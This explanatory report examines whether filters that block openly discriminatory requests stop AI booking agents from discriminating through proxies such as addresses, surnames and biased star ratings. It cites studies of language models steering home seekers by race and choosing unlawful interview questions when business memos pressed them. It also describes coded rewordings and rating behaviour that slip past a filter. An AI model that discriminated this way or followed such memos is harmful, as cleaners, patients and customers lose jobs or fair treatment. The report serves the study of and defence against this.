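# Can blocking explicit discriminatory requests stop a scheduling agent from discriminating through proxies?

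## What does a request filter block, and what does it leave open?

A booking agent is software that chooses or ranks people, time slots or services for a user or a business and can make the booking itself. Amazon's *About Local Booking with Alexa+* describes one that finds hairdressers and masseurs by location and customer reviews, then books the appointment. *Airtasker launches ChatGPT booking for local services* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the Australian marketplace Airtasker opened its listings to ChatGPT in August 2026. Customers can describe a cleaning job, compare offers, accept one and pay without leaving the conversation.

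Discrimination law forbids treating people worse because of protected traits such as race, sex, religion or disability. The most obvious safeguard for a booking agent is a request filter, which is a rule, classifier or trained refusal that blocks requests naming a protected trait. It would block a request like "don't send me a Black cleaner." Whether Black cleaners get their share of the jobs still depends on what the agent does after reading a request.

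### One booking, step by step

Take a home-cleaning platform whose booking agent refuses any request that names race. Its objective, the quantity the developers built it to maximize, is the expected customer rating. A user wants a cleaner on Thursday morning. The agent goes through five steps:

1. It reads the request and declines if the words name a race.
2. It gathers candidates, here the providers (the people whom customers book) who are free on Thursday and live close enough.
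3. It scores each candidate by predicting the rating this user would give.
4. It books the cleaner with the highest score.
5. It adds the result, above all the rating the user leaves, to the data behind its later scores.

The filter acts only on the first step, the request. It correctly allows "a cleaner on Thursday morning." The scheduling agent then decides who gets the job using calendars, distances and old ratings, which the filter never inspects.

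In deployed systems, different companies may run the filter and the ranking. In Amazon's *Home Services SPI*, the assistant Alexa+ talks to the customer, then sends a partner platform the customer's zip code and a description of the job. The partner returns a ranked list of professionals with ratings, reviews, cost estimates and response times. Partners can also offer an "auto-match", in which the partner picks the professional and the customer sees no list. A request filter inside Alexa+ could keep a racist instruction from reaching the partner, but it could not change the order of the partner's list.

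The last step matters more than it seems to because a ranking can reinforce itself. Airtasker's *How our offer ranking system works* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that was trained on the offers customers chose and keeps learning from new choices. Offers at the top are about twice as likely to win the job, though the ranking may not be the cause, since a good model will put first the offers that customers would have picked anyway. Taskrabbit's *How Search Ranking & Tasker Analytics Work* tells workers that completed tasks lift them in the search results and that workers higher up typically get more invitations. A cleaner who starts slightly lower therefore has fewer chances to climb.

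### What a written rule covers

A request filter puts a written policy into software. Taskrabbit's *Anti-Discrimination and Harassment Policy* prohibits refusing a service because of another user's protected class, imposing different terms on that ground, and posting any task or statement that improperly indicates a preference. Offenders can lose their accounts. The request "Don't send me a Black cleaner" clearly violates this policy. But all of the policy's examples and penalties concern users' conduct, and it doesn't mention the order in which Taskrabbit lists its workers. Airbnb's *Nondiscrimination Policy* (2024) is also a set of rules for users, but it also covers perceived traits, so a host may not turn away a guest for a religion the host wrongly believes the guest to have.

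Such rules can also cover some proxies. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected trait, such as a home address in a segregated city. Texas requires ride-hailing companies to forbid drivers from discriminating by a passenger's "location or destination", as well as by race and religion, according to *Anti-Discrimination Policies* (2025) from TDLR, the state's licensing department. The car-sharing company Turo's *Nondiscrimination policy* (2022) also includes residence or geographic location. A filter built on such a list could refuse "nobody from the east side". But someone has to think of each proxy beforehand, and a business that sends cleaners to people's homes cannot stop using location altogether.

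### Filtering, unawareness and instructions to be fair

The phrase "the agent doesn't discriminate by race" could describe any of three different measures. Filtering requests restricts what users can ask for. Unawareness leaves the protected trait out of the data the system uses to make decisions. An instruction to be fair is a standing order to the agent, such as "treat all cleaners equally regardless of race".

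The cleaning platform could have the filter without unawareness. If it stored each cleaner's race and used it in the scores, the filter would still refuse the same requests. A platform could also never record race but have no filter. If it used a language model that takes names and profile photos as input, the model could carry out a request for "no Black cleaners" well enough.

Unawareness is the older and better-studied idea. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) call it ineffective because other features encode the missing trait. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for a lender, makes the same point about lending, where zip codes, surnames and occupations can carry the information. A cleaning platform is likely to hold at least surnames and addresses. A proxy can also be a combination of features. In *Protected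 Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) imagine a company that discovers that 90% of the people who drive a certain car model, live in a certain postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. Someone checking the data one column at a time would not see any of those facts as a proxy for race.

An instruction to be fair can influence only the choices that the language model makes itself. In Amazon's arrangement, the partner's search has fields for the zip code, the service and the details of the job, but none for a fairness instruction, so the instruction can't affect that search. "Fair" is also ambiguous. An agent could reasonably claim to treat everyone equally if it ranks cleaners strictly by expected rating, or if it adjusts the ratings because customers mark Black cleaners down, but the two methods will book different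 people.

### Counting the bookings

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in American law, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Proxies are hard to classify under this distinction. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that when a company uses a proxy by accident, the result usually counts as indirect discrimination. Sharma, however, says disparate treatment generally covers decisions based on demographic information or on proxies for it. On that reading, a ranking that relies on surnames could be direct discrimination even though nobody entered anyone's race.

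Whatever the label, a disparity would show up in the bookings. Suppose that 60 White and 40 Black cleaners offer their time on the platform in a given week, and that the agent books 30 of the White cleaners and 12 of the Black cleaners, once each. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the good outcome, here 50% for White cleaners and 30% for Black cleaners. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, which gives 30 / 50 = 0.6 for Black cleaners. American enforcement agencies long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. It is only a warning because there may be a good explanation, such as the Black cleaners having offered fewer hours that week.

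The same numbers allow a rough estimate of the filter's effect. Suppose two of the 42 customers first asked for a White cleaner, were refused, and then booked in neutral words. On the most generous assumption, both would otherwise have got a White cleaner but ended up with a Black one. Without the filter, the agent would have booked 32 White and 10 Black cleaners, for an impact ratio of 0.47. With it, the agent booked 30 White and 12 Black cleaners, for a ratio of 0.6, which is a real improvement from changing two bookings. But the other 40 customers never used wording the filter blocks, and the agent booked 30 White and 10 Black cleaners for them. The platform's refusal log would show only the two requests that were correctly refused, not the disparity in the other 40 bookings.

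### How a disparity gets past the filter

The simplest way around a request filter is to reword the request. "Someone from the north side" or "a cleaner who'll fit in with the neighbors" names no protected trait. Temp agencies, which connect clients with workers much as a scheduling agent does, have a long record of using such coded language. The agency Area Temps paid $650,000 to settle a suit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that handles workplace discrimination. ABA Journal's *Temp Agency Pays $650K to Settle EEOC Suit* reports that the EEOC alleged staff wrote "chocolate cupcake" for young African-American women and "hockey player" for young White men. The Chicago Reporter describes a recruiter who learned from colleagues that "guapos", Spanish for good-looking, meant Black workers, and that the client wanted the "feos", the ugly ones, who were Latino.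 Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2024) mentions a more recent suit, from fiscal 2023, in which a client allegedly used "code" with its staffing provider.

The parallel with software is limited, because those recruiters knew the code, whereas a user has to find a phrase that the agent happens to act on. The filter also has a problem that the recruiters did not, because people can make the same request for different reasons. A request for a Spanish-speaking cleaner may come from someone who wants to avoid Black cleaners or, in identical words, from someone whose mother speaks only Spanish. A business can also reword, as when a company that wants to exclude an ethnic group deliberately selects on postal code instead, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call masking.

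Users can also get the discrimination they want without asking for it, if the agent learns from their behavior. A customer might cancel whenever the platform assigns a Black cleaner, or give Black cleaners four stars and White cleaners five. If the agent's job is to predict this customer's ratings and it does so well, it will stop sending Black cleaners, even though the customer never made a request the filter could block. Airbnb's search once included something similar. D3 at Harvard's *Airbnb*, a student essay, lists among roughly 200 factors the likelihood that a host would accept the guest, judged by the host's past behavior. Such a factor could spare guests some rejections from prejudiced hosts by showing those guests fewer homes.

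The best-documented case of software copying people's past choices dates from the 1980s, when an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to select applicants and adjusted it until its decisions resembled the human selectors' earlier ones. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that matching those decisions meant giving negative weights to women and non-Caucasian applicants. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program had replicated the selectors' existing discrimination and that the school had broken the law. The programmer had entered the weights by hand, so an investigator could find them, but a model that learns from bookings may contain no explicit weight for sex or race.

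A request filter also leaves open disparities that nobody involved in the booking wants. When a customer asks for a good cleaner and the platform tries to satisfy that customer, racial differences in ratings can still disadvantage non-White workers. Sora Jun, Tristan Botelho and two colleagues studied nearly 70,000 ratings on a home-services platform, looking only at men. White workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to receive a perfect score, Rice Business reports, and they averaged 4.79 stars against 4.72 for non-White workers, according to JBHE's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*. Because the platform used ratings to calculate pay, non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar White workers made, according to *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*.

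The pay formula is specific to that platform, but the cleaning agent would rely on ratings skewed in the same way. Even with a gap of only 0.07 stars, an agent that always books the top score would choose a cleaner rated 4.79 over an equally good one rated 4.72 whenever both are free. The groups' ratings overlap a great deal, so many non-White cleaners would still come first. But bookings overall would tilt toward White cleaners, and a filter on requests would not change that.

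Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues show how a model can pass on this kind of bias without access to the protected trait. They removed the trait from the training data and corrupted some of the outcomes for the disadvantaged group. In one test, the model predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year. With the original data, it recognized high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. When the researchers relabeled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, the gap grew to 21 points. The remaining features in that dataset identified a person's sex very well. In another dataset, on employment, they indicated ethnicity only weakly. Even relabeling every employed person in the disadvantaged group as unemployed widened the gap only from 5 points to 9, which was not statistically significant. These tests did not use booking data, and mislabeling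 a fifth of a group's successes is far cruder than the bias in customers' star ratings. Still, a biased customer who gives four stars for a five-star job corrupts an outcome in the same way, and how much harm that does will depend partly on how strongly a platform's other data indicate race.

### Who bears the cost

In the running example, the cleaners are harmed because they get fewer jobs and earn less. In other cases, the people an agent schedules are harmed. A clinic's agent that saves the best slots for patients likely to turn up could disadvantage those who depend on a bad bus line, and the Texas rule exists to protect passengers. Even an unprejudiced user can lose when the agent passes over the better cleaner because of a skewed rating.

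Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that victims of accidental proxy discrimination may not realize that it is happening. Taskrabbit shows workers their average position in search results and how their visibility compares with others in the city. A Black worker could learn from this that she ranks low, but not whether other Black workers do too.

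## Why can an optimizer discriminate without being told the protected trait?

A cleaning platform's booking agent can treat cleaners differently by race even if the platform has never recorded anyone's race. The other data may reveal race well enough for the agent to infer it, and training will encourage this whenever race helps to predict the target, meaning the outcome the agent is trained to predict. The target may also already contain the discrimination, as when customers give Black cleaners lower ratings for equally good work. The agent can then discriminate without any information about race. Deleting surnames and addresses can make race harder to infer, but it doesn't correct a biased target.

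### Redundant encoding

A protected trait is redundantly encoded when other features can predict it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes redundant encoding in a catalog of discriminatory practices, where a company replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is essentially equivalent in practice. For example, if a gay man deletes the Facebook entry stating which sex interests him, this almost surely doesn't hide that he is gay, because an informal study predicted this from men's male friends' preferences. Redundant encoding can have an effect even if nobody knows it exists. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives it as the reason that ignoring the protected trait, known as unawareness, is ineffective.

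Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose that 30% of a platform's providers belong to some group. The platform stores three features, such as a part of town, a type of first name and a habit of working on Sundays, and each is three times as common among members as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, each feature multiplies the odds of membership by three. The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. One feature raises them to 1.29, a probability of 56%. A second raises the probability to 79%, and a third to 92%.

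The calculation assumes that the features are conditionally independent, meaning that within each group, having one of them makes the others no more or less likely, but real features overlap. If the providers with the typical first name were exactly the ones who lived in that part of town, the second feature would add nothing. Also, if each feature occurs in 60% of members and 20% of non-members, only about 7% of providers have all three. But a platform stores far more than three features, and the absence of a feature is informative too, since a provider with none of the three has only a 5% chance of being a member.

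Dwork and colleagues also considered letting users of an online service name the attributes it should ignore, which is close to a request filter. They warned that other attributes might encode the named ones without the user, the advertising network or the advertisers realizing it. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that, with enough variables, a model will determine how much membership in a protected class matters to the outcome even if no one supplies membership as an input.

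### Why training favors proxies

A redundant encoding does harm only if the agent's decisions depend on it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, explain why they usually will. Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, and training finds the combination of features that best predicts those outcomes, regardless of why it does. If the protected trait helps to predict the outcome, and no permitted feature captures the same information more directly, training will give weight to any feature that partly reveals the trait, because doing so reduces the model's errors. Prince and Schwarcz call such a trait "directly predictive" and consider proxy discrimination virtually inevitable when the law forbids using the trait.

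The illustration can be extended to show the size of the effect. Suppose customers give members of the group 0.05 stars less than other cleaners for the same work. A new cleaner has no ratings yet, so the agent has to predict them from the three features, which otherwise have no bearing on ratings. The prediction with the smallest average squared error starts from the non-members' average and subtracts 0.05 times the probability of membership:

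| What the agent knows about a new cleaner | Probability of membership | Stars subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0.015 |
| One feature | 56% | 0.028 |
| Two features | 79% | 0.040 |
| All three features | 92% | 0.046 |

An agent that knew everyone's group would subtract 0.05 stars from members and nothing from anybody else. The unaware agent subtracts 0.046 stars from every new cleaner with all three features, including the 8% who don't belong to the group and whom customers would have rated normally. A member with none of the features loses almost nothing. The unaware agent therefore harms people who resemble the group in the data, whether or not they belong to it. When a variable in a model picks up the effect of one the developers left out, statisticians call it omitted variable bias.

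How long a model keeps relying on a proxy depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish several cases:

- **Causal.** The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, and no other variable predicts it as well. A model that may not use genetic tests can use visits to a support group's website instead.
- **Opaque.** Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more safely than young men, and care is hard to measure. Sensors that record sudden stops could eventually make sex unnecessary.
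- **Indirect.** A job may need tall people, and a model that lacks data on height may infer sex from Netflix viewing because sex predicts height. The problem disappears once someone records height.

Better data will therefore sometimes help a scheduling agent discriminate less. A moving company's agent might favor men because it has no data on who can lift a piano, and a lifting test would supply that data. But if customers give Black cleaners lower ratings because they are Black, race itself is a cause of the lower ratings, and more data about the cleaners would let the model predict the customers' prejudice more accurately.

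Lawmakers have tried banning the obvious proxies. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers and health insurers from using family medical history as well as genetic tests. Laws in New York and California extended the definition of race to include hair texture and hairstyles. Prince and Schwarcz think such bans can stop a person who deliberately picks a proxy, but that a model will use less intuitive ones instead, such as purchases of hair products.

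Prince and Schwarcz base their argument on how training works and on hypothetical cases, but there is also experimental evidence. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the remaining features revealed the protected trait on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a set of chest X-rays, the score for the patient's sex was 0.998. The researchers then relabeled every woman with a chest disease in the training data as healthy. The gap between the shares of sick men and sick women that the model recognized rose from 1 to 48 percentage points. This strongly supports Prince and Schwarcz, since an X-ray has no column for sex that anyone could delete. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features one by one from tables of income and employment data, biased labels did less damage. Removing proxies can therefore work if developers remove enough of them, which is easier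 in a small table than in a platform's full records.

### When the target is biased

An agent doesn't need to reconstruct the protected trait when the disparity is already in the number it maximizes. In a second illustration, the agent sees only ratings. The cleaners belong to two equally large and equally skilled groups. Ratings in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10 stars, but customers' bias has put one group's mean 0.05 stars below the other's. The agent books the top 20% of all cleaners.

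To leave 20% of the combined pool above it, the cutoff must lie 0.62 standard deviations above the favored group's mean and 1.12 above the other group's. The agent then books 26.8% of the favored group and 13.2% of the other, an impact ratio of 13.2 / 26.8 = 0.49. A bias of one-twentieth of a star therefore gives cleaners in the disfavored group about half the chance of a booking that equally good cleaners in the favored group have.

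The effect grows as the agent becomes more selective. If it booked the top half, the rates would be 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67. If it booked only the top 5%, they would be 7.4% and 2.6%, a ratio of 0.35. Actual star ratings cluster near five instead of following a normal distribution, so these figures don't predict the rates on any platform. But they show why a rating gap that looks trivial on a profile page can greatly affect who gets booked when an agent picks only the top-rated people.

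Deleting names, photos and addresses would not change any booking in this example. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) described the same problem to the EEOC. It explains that if an employer has rated disabled workers lower for equal performance, a computer can't detect this and takes the ratings as ground truth. It also points out that someone has to turn a vague idea such as a "good" employee into something measurable, and that each way of doing so can affect protected groups differently. Star ratings and punctuality are both reasonable measures of a good cleaner, but prejudice is likely to distort star ratings much more than arrival times.

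The two mechanisms can also work together. In the example of the new cleaner, biased ratings made group membership predictive, and reconstruction then extended the bias to people whom no customer had rated yet.

It is hard to say whether a model trained on such ratings is faulty, because the ratings are wrong about how well people clean but may be accurate about how satisfied customers say they are. Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good", and they think American employment law deals more easily with the first kind. The same booking agent could be either kind, depending on whether the platform says it is predicting quality or satisfaction.

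### When unawareness works, and when it backfires

Unawareness works under some conditions, such as when the features the agent uses, taken together, carry no information about the trait. Any score calculated from them then has the same distribution in every group, so selection rates will be equal apart from chance, even if the training target was biased. This condition is demanding because it rules out combinations of features that reveal the trait, as well as single features that do. It also applies to ratings, so an agent that sees only skewed ratings fails to meet it.

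Unawareness can also work if the target is unbiased and the trait adds nothing to prediction once the agent has the other features. Reconstructing the trait then wouldn't improve the agent's predictions. Selection rates may still differ between groups. For example, if a job requires a certificate for handling chemicals and one group holds it more often, the agent will book that group more often. The agent isn't using the certificate as a proxy for the trait, though the requirement may still need to be justified under indirect discrimination law.

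A platform can't easily confirm either condition without knowing its providers' groups. Prince and Schwarcz report that most American states ban insurers from collecting data on suspect characteristics such as race, and argue that firms and regulators need that data to find out whether a model discriminates by proxy. A company that doesn't record these characteristics may sincerely believe it has solved the problem.

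The US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a safe harbor from disparate-impact liability for housing algorithms that used no protected variables or close proxies (Xiang, 2022), but it dropped the language on algorithms from its final rule. If the proposal had covered booking agents, an agent that relied on biased ratings might have qualified, depending on whether a star rating counts as a "close proxy" for race.

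Sometimes leaving the trait out makes matters worse. In the second illustration, a cleaner rated 4.75 in the marked-down group is as skilled as one rated 4.80 in the other group. An agent that doesn't know the groups will book someone rated 4.78 from the other group ahead of the better cleaner rated 4.75. If the agent knew the groups and the size of the bias, it could add 0.05 stars to the marked-down ratings. Both groups' selection rates would then be 20%, and customers would get better cleaners. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes the legal difficulty as a paradox, because a company has to consider the protected trait to avoid disparate impact, but doing so exposes it to disparate treatment.

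A model can also make inaccurate predictions about a minority because it was trained mostly on data about the majority. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer with a few excellent older workers whose credentials differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. The model will probably learn to give the older workers' credentials less weight. Without age data, it can't learn that different credentials matter for older and younger workers, unless other features reveal age.

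Knowing the protected trait does not by itself stop an optimizer from discriminating. Hardt and colleagues calculated how a lender would use 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than White or Asian people to qualify for a loan when the lender used one cutoff for everyone. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups. When the lender instead set a separate cutoff for each race to maximize profit, Black people who would not default still had a significantly harder time qualifying. Information about race helps disadvantaged people only if the system's objective or constraints make it use the information that way.

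### Does correlation make a feature a proxy?

A platform can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a cleaner who lives an hour away is more likely to arrive late, whatever the cleaner's race. In a segregated city, distance will also correlate with race, as will many other useful features. If correlation alone made a feature discriminatory, the agent could use almost no features.

Employers have met the same problem. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose tool predicted which employees would soon quit. Distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. Evolv removed it because residential segregation can link distance to race, while other companies kept using it. They acknowledge that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected trait to cause worry, or how relevant it must be to justify its use.

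The platform's reply is convincing against definitions based only on correlation. Ceccon and colleagues call any feature that correlates with a protected attribute a "proxy", which suits their aim of measuring risk. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on a variable's permissible "proxy power". A cap has the advantage of being a definite rule, but it would treat a surname and a travel distance the same if they revealed race equally well, even though only the distance helps predict whether someone will be late.

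Prince and Schwarcz's narrower definition answers the objection better. They count a neutral practice as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from disproportionately harming the protected group. Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once an analyst controlled for applicants' genetic risk, but it would probably predict them just as well after the analyst controlled for race. On this definition, the model therefore discriminates by proxy on genetic information but not on race, even if Black customers pay more.

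Distance passes this test because it should predict lateness about equally well among cleaners of the same race. The three features in the first illustration fail because they predict ratings only by revealing a cleaner's group, and they predict nothing once an analyst controls for group.

The test is less useful when the target is biased. If ratings are stable, a cleaner's old rating predicts the next one just as well among cleaners of the same race. The rating passes the test, even though it produced an impact ratio of 0.49 between equally skilled groups. Someone who used only this test on the booking agent would therefore miss the bias in the ratings. This limitation is partly by design, since Prince and Schwarcz define directly predictive traits in terms of correctly labeled data.

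A result by Hardt and colleagues points to a deeper difficulty. They propose a criterion called equalized odds, under which a prediction may depend on the protected trait only through the true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision about loans, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must people who would not. The criterion is meant to stop a model from using group membership as a stand-in for the outcome. They then describe two situations that it can't tell apart:

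- A lender combines an applicant's financial record with the language spoken at home. The language reveals the applicant's group and says nothing else about repayment. Using it looks like profiling.
- A lender uses only income, which directly determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. This doesn't seem directly discriminatory.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and the lender's best scores have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no test based only on those quantities can distinguish the two situations. Even the individual features aren't enough to tell them apart, because the "income" column can equal the sum of the "language" and "financial record" columns. An analyst has to know what the columns mean or make assumptions about what causes what.

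The control test can also miss this problem. In the profiling case, the lender's combined score predicts repayment just as well after an analyst controls for group, because the score already contains information about the group. The analyst has to test the separate features to find the problem, and a platform that buys a finished "reliability score" from another company may not have those features.

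Equalized odds can also miss discrimination when ratings are biased. It always permits a perfectly accurate prediction, which Hardt and colleagues consider a strength, and it probably is one for loan defaults. But if the "true outcome" is whether a customer will give five stars, an agent that perfectly predicts prejudiced customers' ratings satisfies the criterion.

A more recent definition uses logic instead of statistics. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) start from abductive explanations, which are sets of facts about a person that guarantee the decision whatever the person's other features are. They look for sets that would lose this guarantee if any fact were removed. They also add background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy. A feature is a proxy if, in some context,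 the protected trait can be deduced from the context and the feature's value together but not from the context alone. An explanation that doesn't include the trait counts as a factor of proxy discrimination if every real person it fits has the same value of that trait.

Sonna and Grastien give an example from a simplified set of German credit data. The model rates an applicant called Yahya a good risk, and five facts are enough to explain the rating, including that he is single and wants the loan for a car. The explanation doesn't mention sex, but the data contain no single woman who borrowed for a car, so it can apply only to men. An older test checks whether the decision changes when only Yahya's sex is changed. Sonna and Grastien prove that this test is unreliable whenever a proxy exists. Two models can agree about every real person and still get different test results, because the test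 may involve a person who can't exist, here a single woman borrowing for a car.

This definition is too narrow for most booking data because it requires strict deduction. The three features in the first illustration would not count as a proxy, because they reveal membership with only 92% probability. One single woman with a car loan would likewise break the rule behind Yahya's case, a rule that may reflect the dataset more than it reflects German borrowers. A large platform's records will nearly always contain such exceptions.

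Sonna and Grastien's treatment of fairness is more useful for scheduling. They judge Yahya's decision fair despite the proxy, because women who are not single but have the same age, savings and loan duration also count as good risks. They assume that the same aptitude can show up differently in different groups, and they require equal treatment of equal aptitude. Fairness may then require an explanation that includes the protected trait or its proxies. By this standard, a 4.75 rating in the marked-down group should count the same as a 4.80 in the other, and the unaware agent treats cleaners in the marked-down group unfairly. The theory assumes that the two ratings reflect equal skill, which someone still has to establish.

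The platform is therefore right that correlation alone doesn't make distance a proxy, but it could still face a disparate-impact claim, which doesn't require one. Prince and Schwarcz explain that where such claims are available, if a practice disproportionately affects a protected group, the business must show a legitimate need for it. Even then, the business can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. A platform that ranks cleaners by distance to avoid late arrivals might have to explain why it didn't use their punctuality records instead.

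## How well do refusals and rules stop discriminatory requests?

A request filter can stop most openly discriminatory requests if its developers train it for one kind of business. The American property website Zillow built one to prevent steering, which means guiding people toward or away from neighborhoods because of a protected trait. Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) describes a system that can check the user's message before a language model answers it, and then check the answer. Zillow first deployed the system internally for testing, and released its core classifier as open-source software in May 2024 (Zillow, 2024).

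### What a trained filter catches

In *FairHome*, Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on about 75,000 examples, labeled under guidelines from legal experts, and tested it on 100 property queries. They compared it with a block list of forbidden phrases and with language models asked to judge whether each query followed the law. Recall is the share of violations that a method caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

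| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Block list | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large, with examples | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Zillow's classifier | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The recall figures are consistent with a sample of 50 violations, of which the classifier caught 42. With so few cases, its true recall could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

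Cruder filters also block requests they should allow. Zillow's engineers point out that a stop list containing "Indian" would block searches for the city of Indian Wells, California. When they instead told a language model to refuse queries that mention protected classes, it refused someone looking for a home with accessible features. A cleaning platform with the same rule could refuse a deaf customer who wants a cleaner who knows sign language.

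The classifier may catch some veiled requests too, since Bagalkotkar and colleagues count "recommend real estate agents who look like me" as a violation. But they created violations partly by inserting phrases from a list into innocent queries, so their test is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle customers who try to hide what they want.

A model can refuse the discriminatory part of a request and still help with the rest. *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model, Llama 3 8B, trained to do this after explaining the legal problem. In the paper's example, a Christian user wants neighborhoods in Irvine, California, that have beach access and suit the user's beliefs. GPT-4o recommended neighborhoods with churches, while the new model declined to choose by religion and suggested places near the sea.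 On a set of requests designed to test compliance, a language model acting as judge preferred the new model's answer in 48% of cases and GPT-4o's in 7%, with the rest tied.

This is more useful than a flat refusal, but the model that picks the neighborhoods has still read that the user is Christian. A judge who sees one answer at a time can't tell whether a Muslim user would have received the same list.

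### The same request from different people

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for race in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to recommend five zip codes in each of four American cities. The prompts described the home seeker as Black, Hispanic or White, or didn't mention race.

When the prompt gave only the person's race, in every city at least one model steered Black users toward zip codes with more Black residents and White users toward zip codes with more White residents. Usually, more models did this when the prompt also included ordinary preferences about the home or neighborhood. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet sent Black users with typical family preferences to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures.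 They sent other users with the same preferences mostly to the North Side.

In Houston, adding preferences removed or reversed the steering of Black users toward Black areas, and requests about budget and commuting produced little steering in the other three cities. Having the models work out the user's priorities before recommending anything often weakened steering for Black users but sometimes reversed it for Hispanic users.

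None of these users asked for a segregated neighborhood, so a filter on discriminatory requests would have had nothing to block. A booking agent could likewise offer different cleaners to two customers who typed the same request. The prompts in this audit stated the users' race, so the results may not apply to assistants that infer race from personal data.

### When the business supplies the reason

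A booking agent also takes instructions from the business that runs it, and these can sound more legitimate than a customer's prejudice. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested how models respond to such instructions in hiring. The study had 18 models choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, 50 of them unlawful under US federal law. Nine attorneys checked the bank and agreed with 87% of the unlawful labels and 98% of the lawful ones. A model choosing at random would pick unlawful questions 25% of the time.

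When the prompt described only the job, no model exceeded 6.6%. The researchers then added one of four memos:

- A hiring manager wanted to know about applicants' home situation and health.
- A senior leader acknowledged the hiring guidelines but overrode them.
- An internal policy made certain personal areas mandatory.
- An insurance carrier required candidates without pre-existing conditions.

Each memo raised the rate of unlawful questions, and the policy and insurance memos raised it most. Under the insurance memo, unlawful questions made up 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's choices, far above chance. The rate was 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's and Mistral's newer models also tended to do better than their older ones, so figures from 2024 models probably overstate the problem in current ones.

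Good behavior without pressure did not reliably predict good behavior under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode switched off, chose no unlawful questions when it saw only the job duties, but 63.4% of its choices were unlawful when it was given the policy memo. Among human resources professionals, in groups of about 40 people, the same memo raised the rate from 1.2% to 11.6%. Nine of the 18 models did worse than that.

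An instruction to obey the law lowered the rates for both professionals and models. When the prompt named the relevant statutes and regulations, the professionals' rate under the policy memo fell to 1.9%. The models' rates fell by a median of 10.6 percentage points under the policy memo and 7.5 points under the insurance memo. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across the four memos dropped from 36.9% to 1.2%. Quoting the laws at length added little, so Nghiem and colleagues suggest that the models already knew the law and needed an instruction to follow it.

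The memos come close to asking for discrimination outright, so a separate filter that read them might have blocked some. The questions are harder to filter because several of the unlawful ones that models chose most often used operational terms. For example, "What are your childcare arrangements?" names no protected trait that a filter could detect. A manager filling a weekly schedule might ask it as casually as whether someone can work on Fridays, but the bank classifies availability questions as lawful and the childcare question as unlawful.

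HireWatch covers the choice of questions, not of people, and an unlawful question doesn't by itself keep anyone from getting a job. The effect of an official-sounding reason does carry over to scheduling. For example, a cleaning company could tell its booking agent that the insurer wants only cleaners with no history of back trouble.

### When nobody names the trait

Fairness training can fail in another way. A model may learn to be careful when it reads a label such as "Hispanic woman" without becoming any fairer when it has to work out the same fact. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested this on 14 models, ranging from GPT-4o and small open models to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, one of which human raters had marked as better for the person described. Each model faced a dilemma in three versions:

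1. The text contained no demographic information, which gave a baseline decision.
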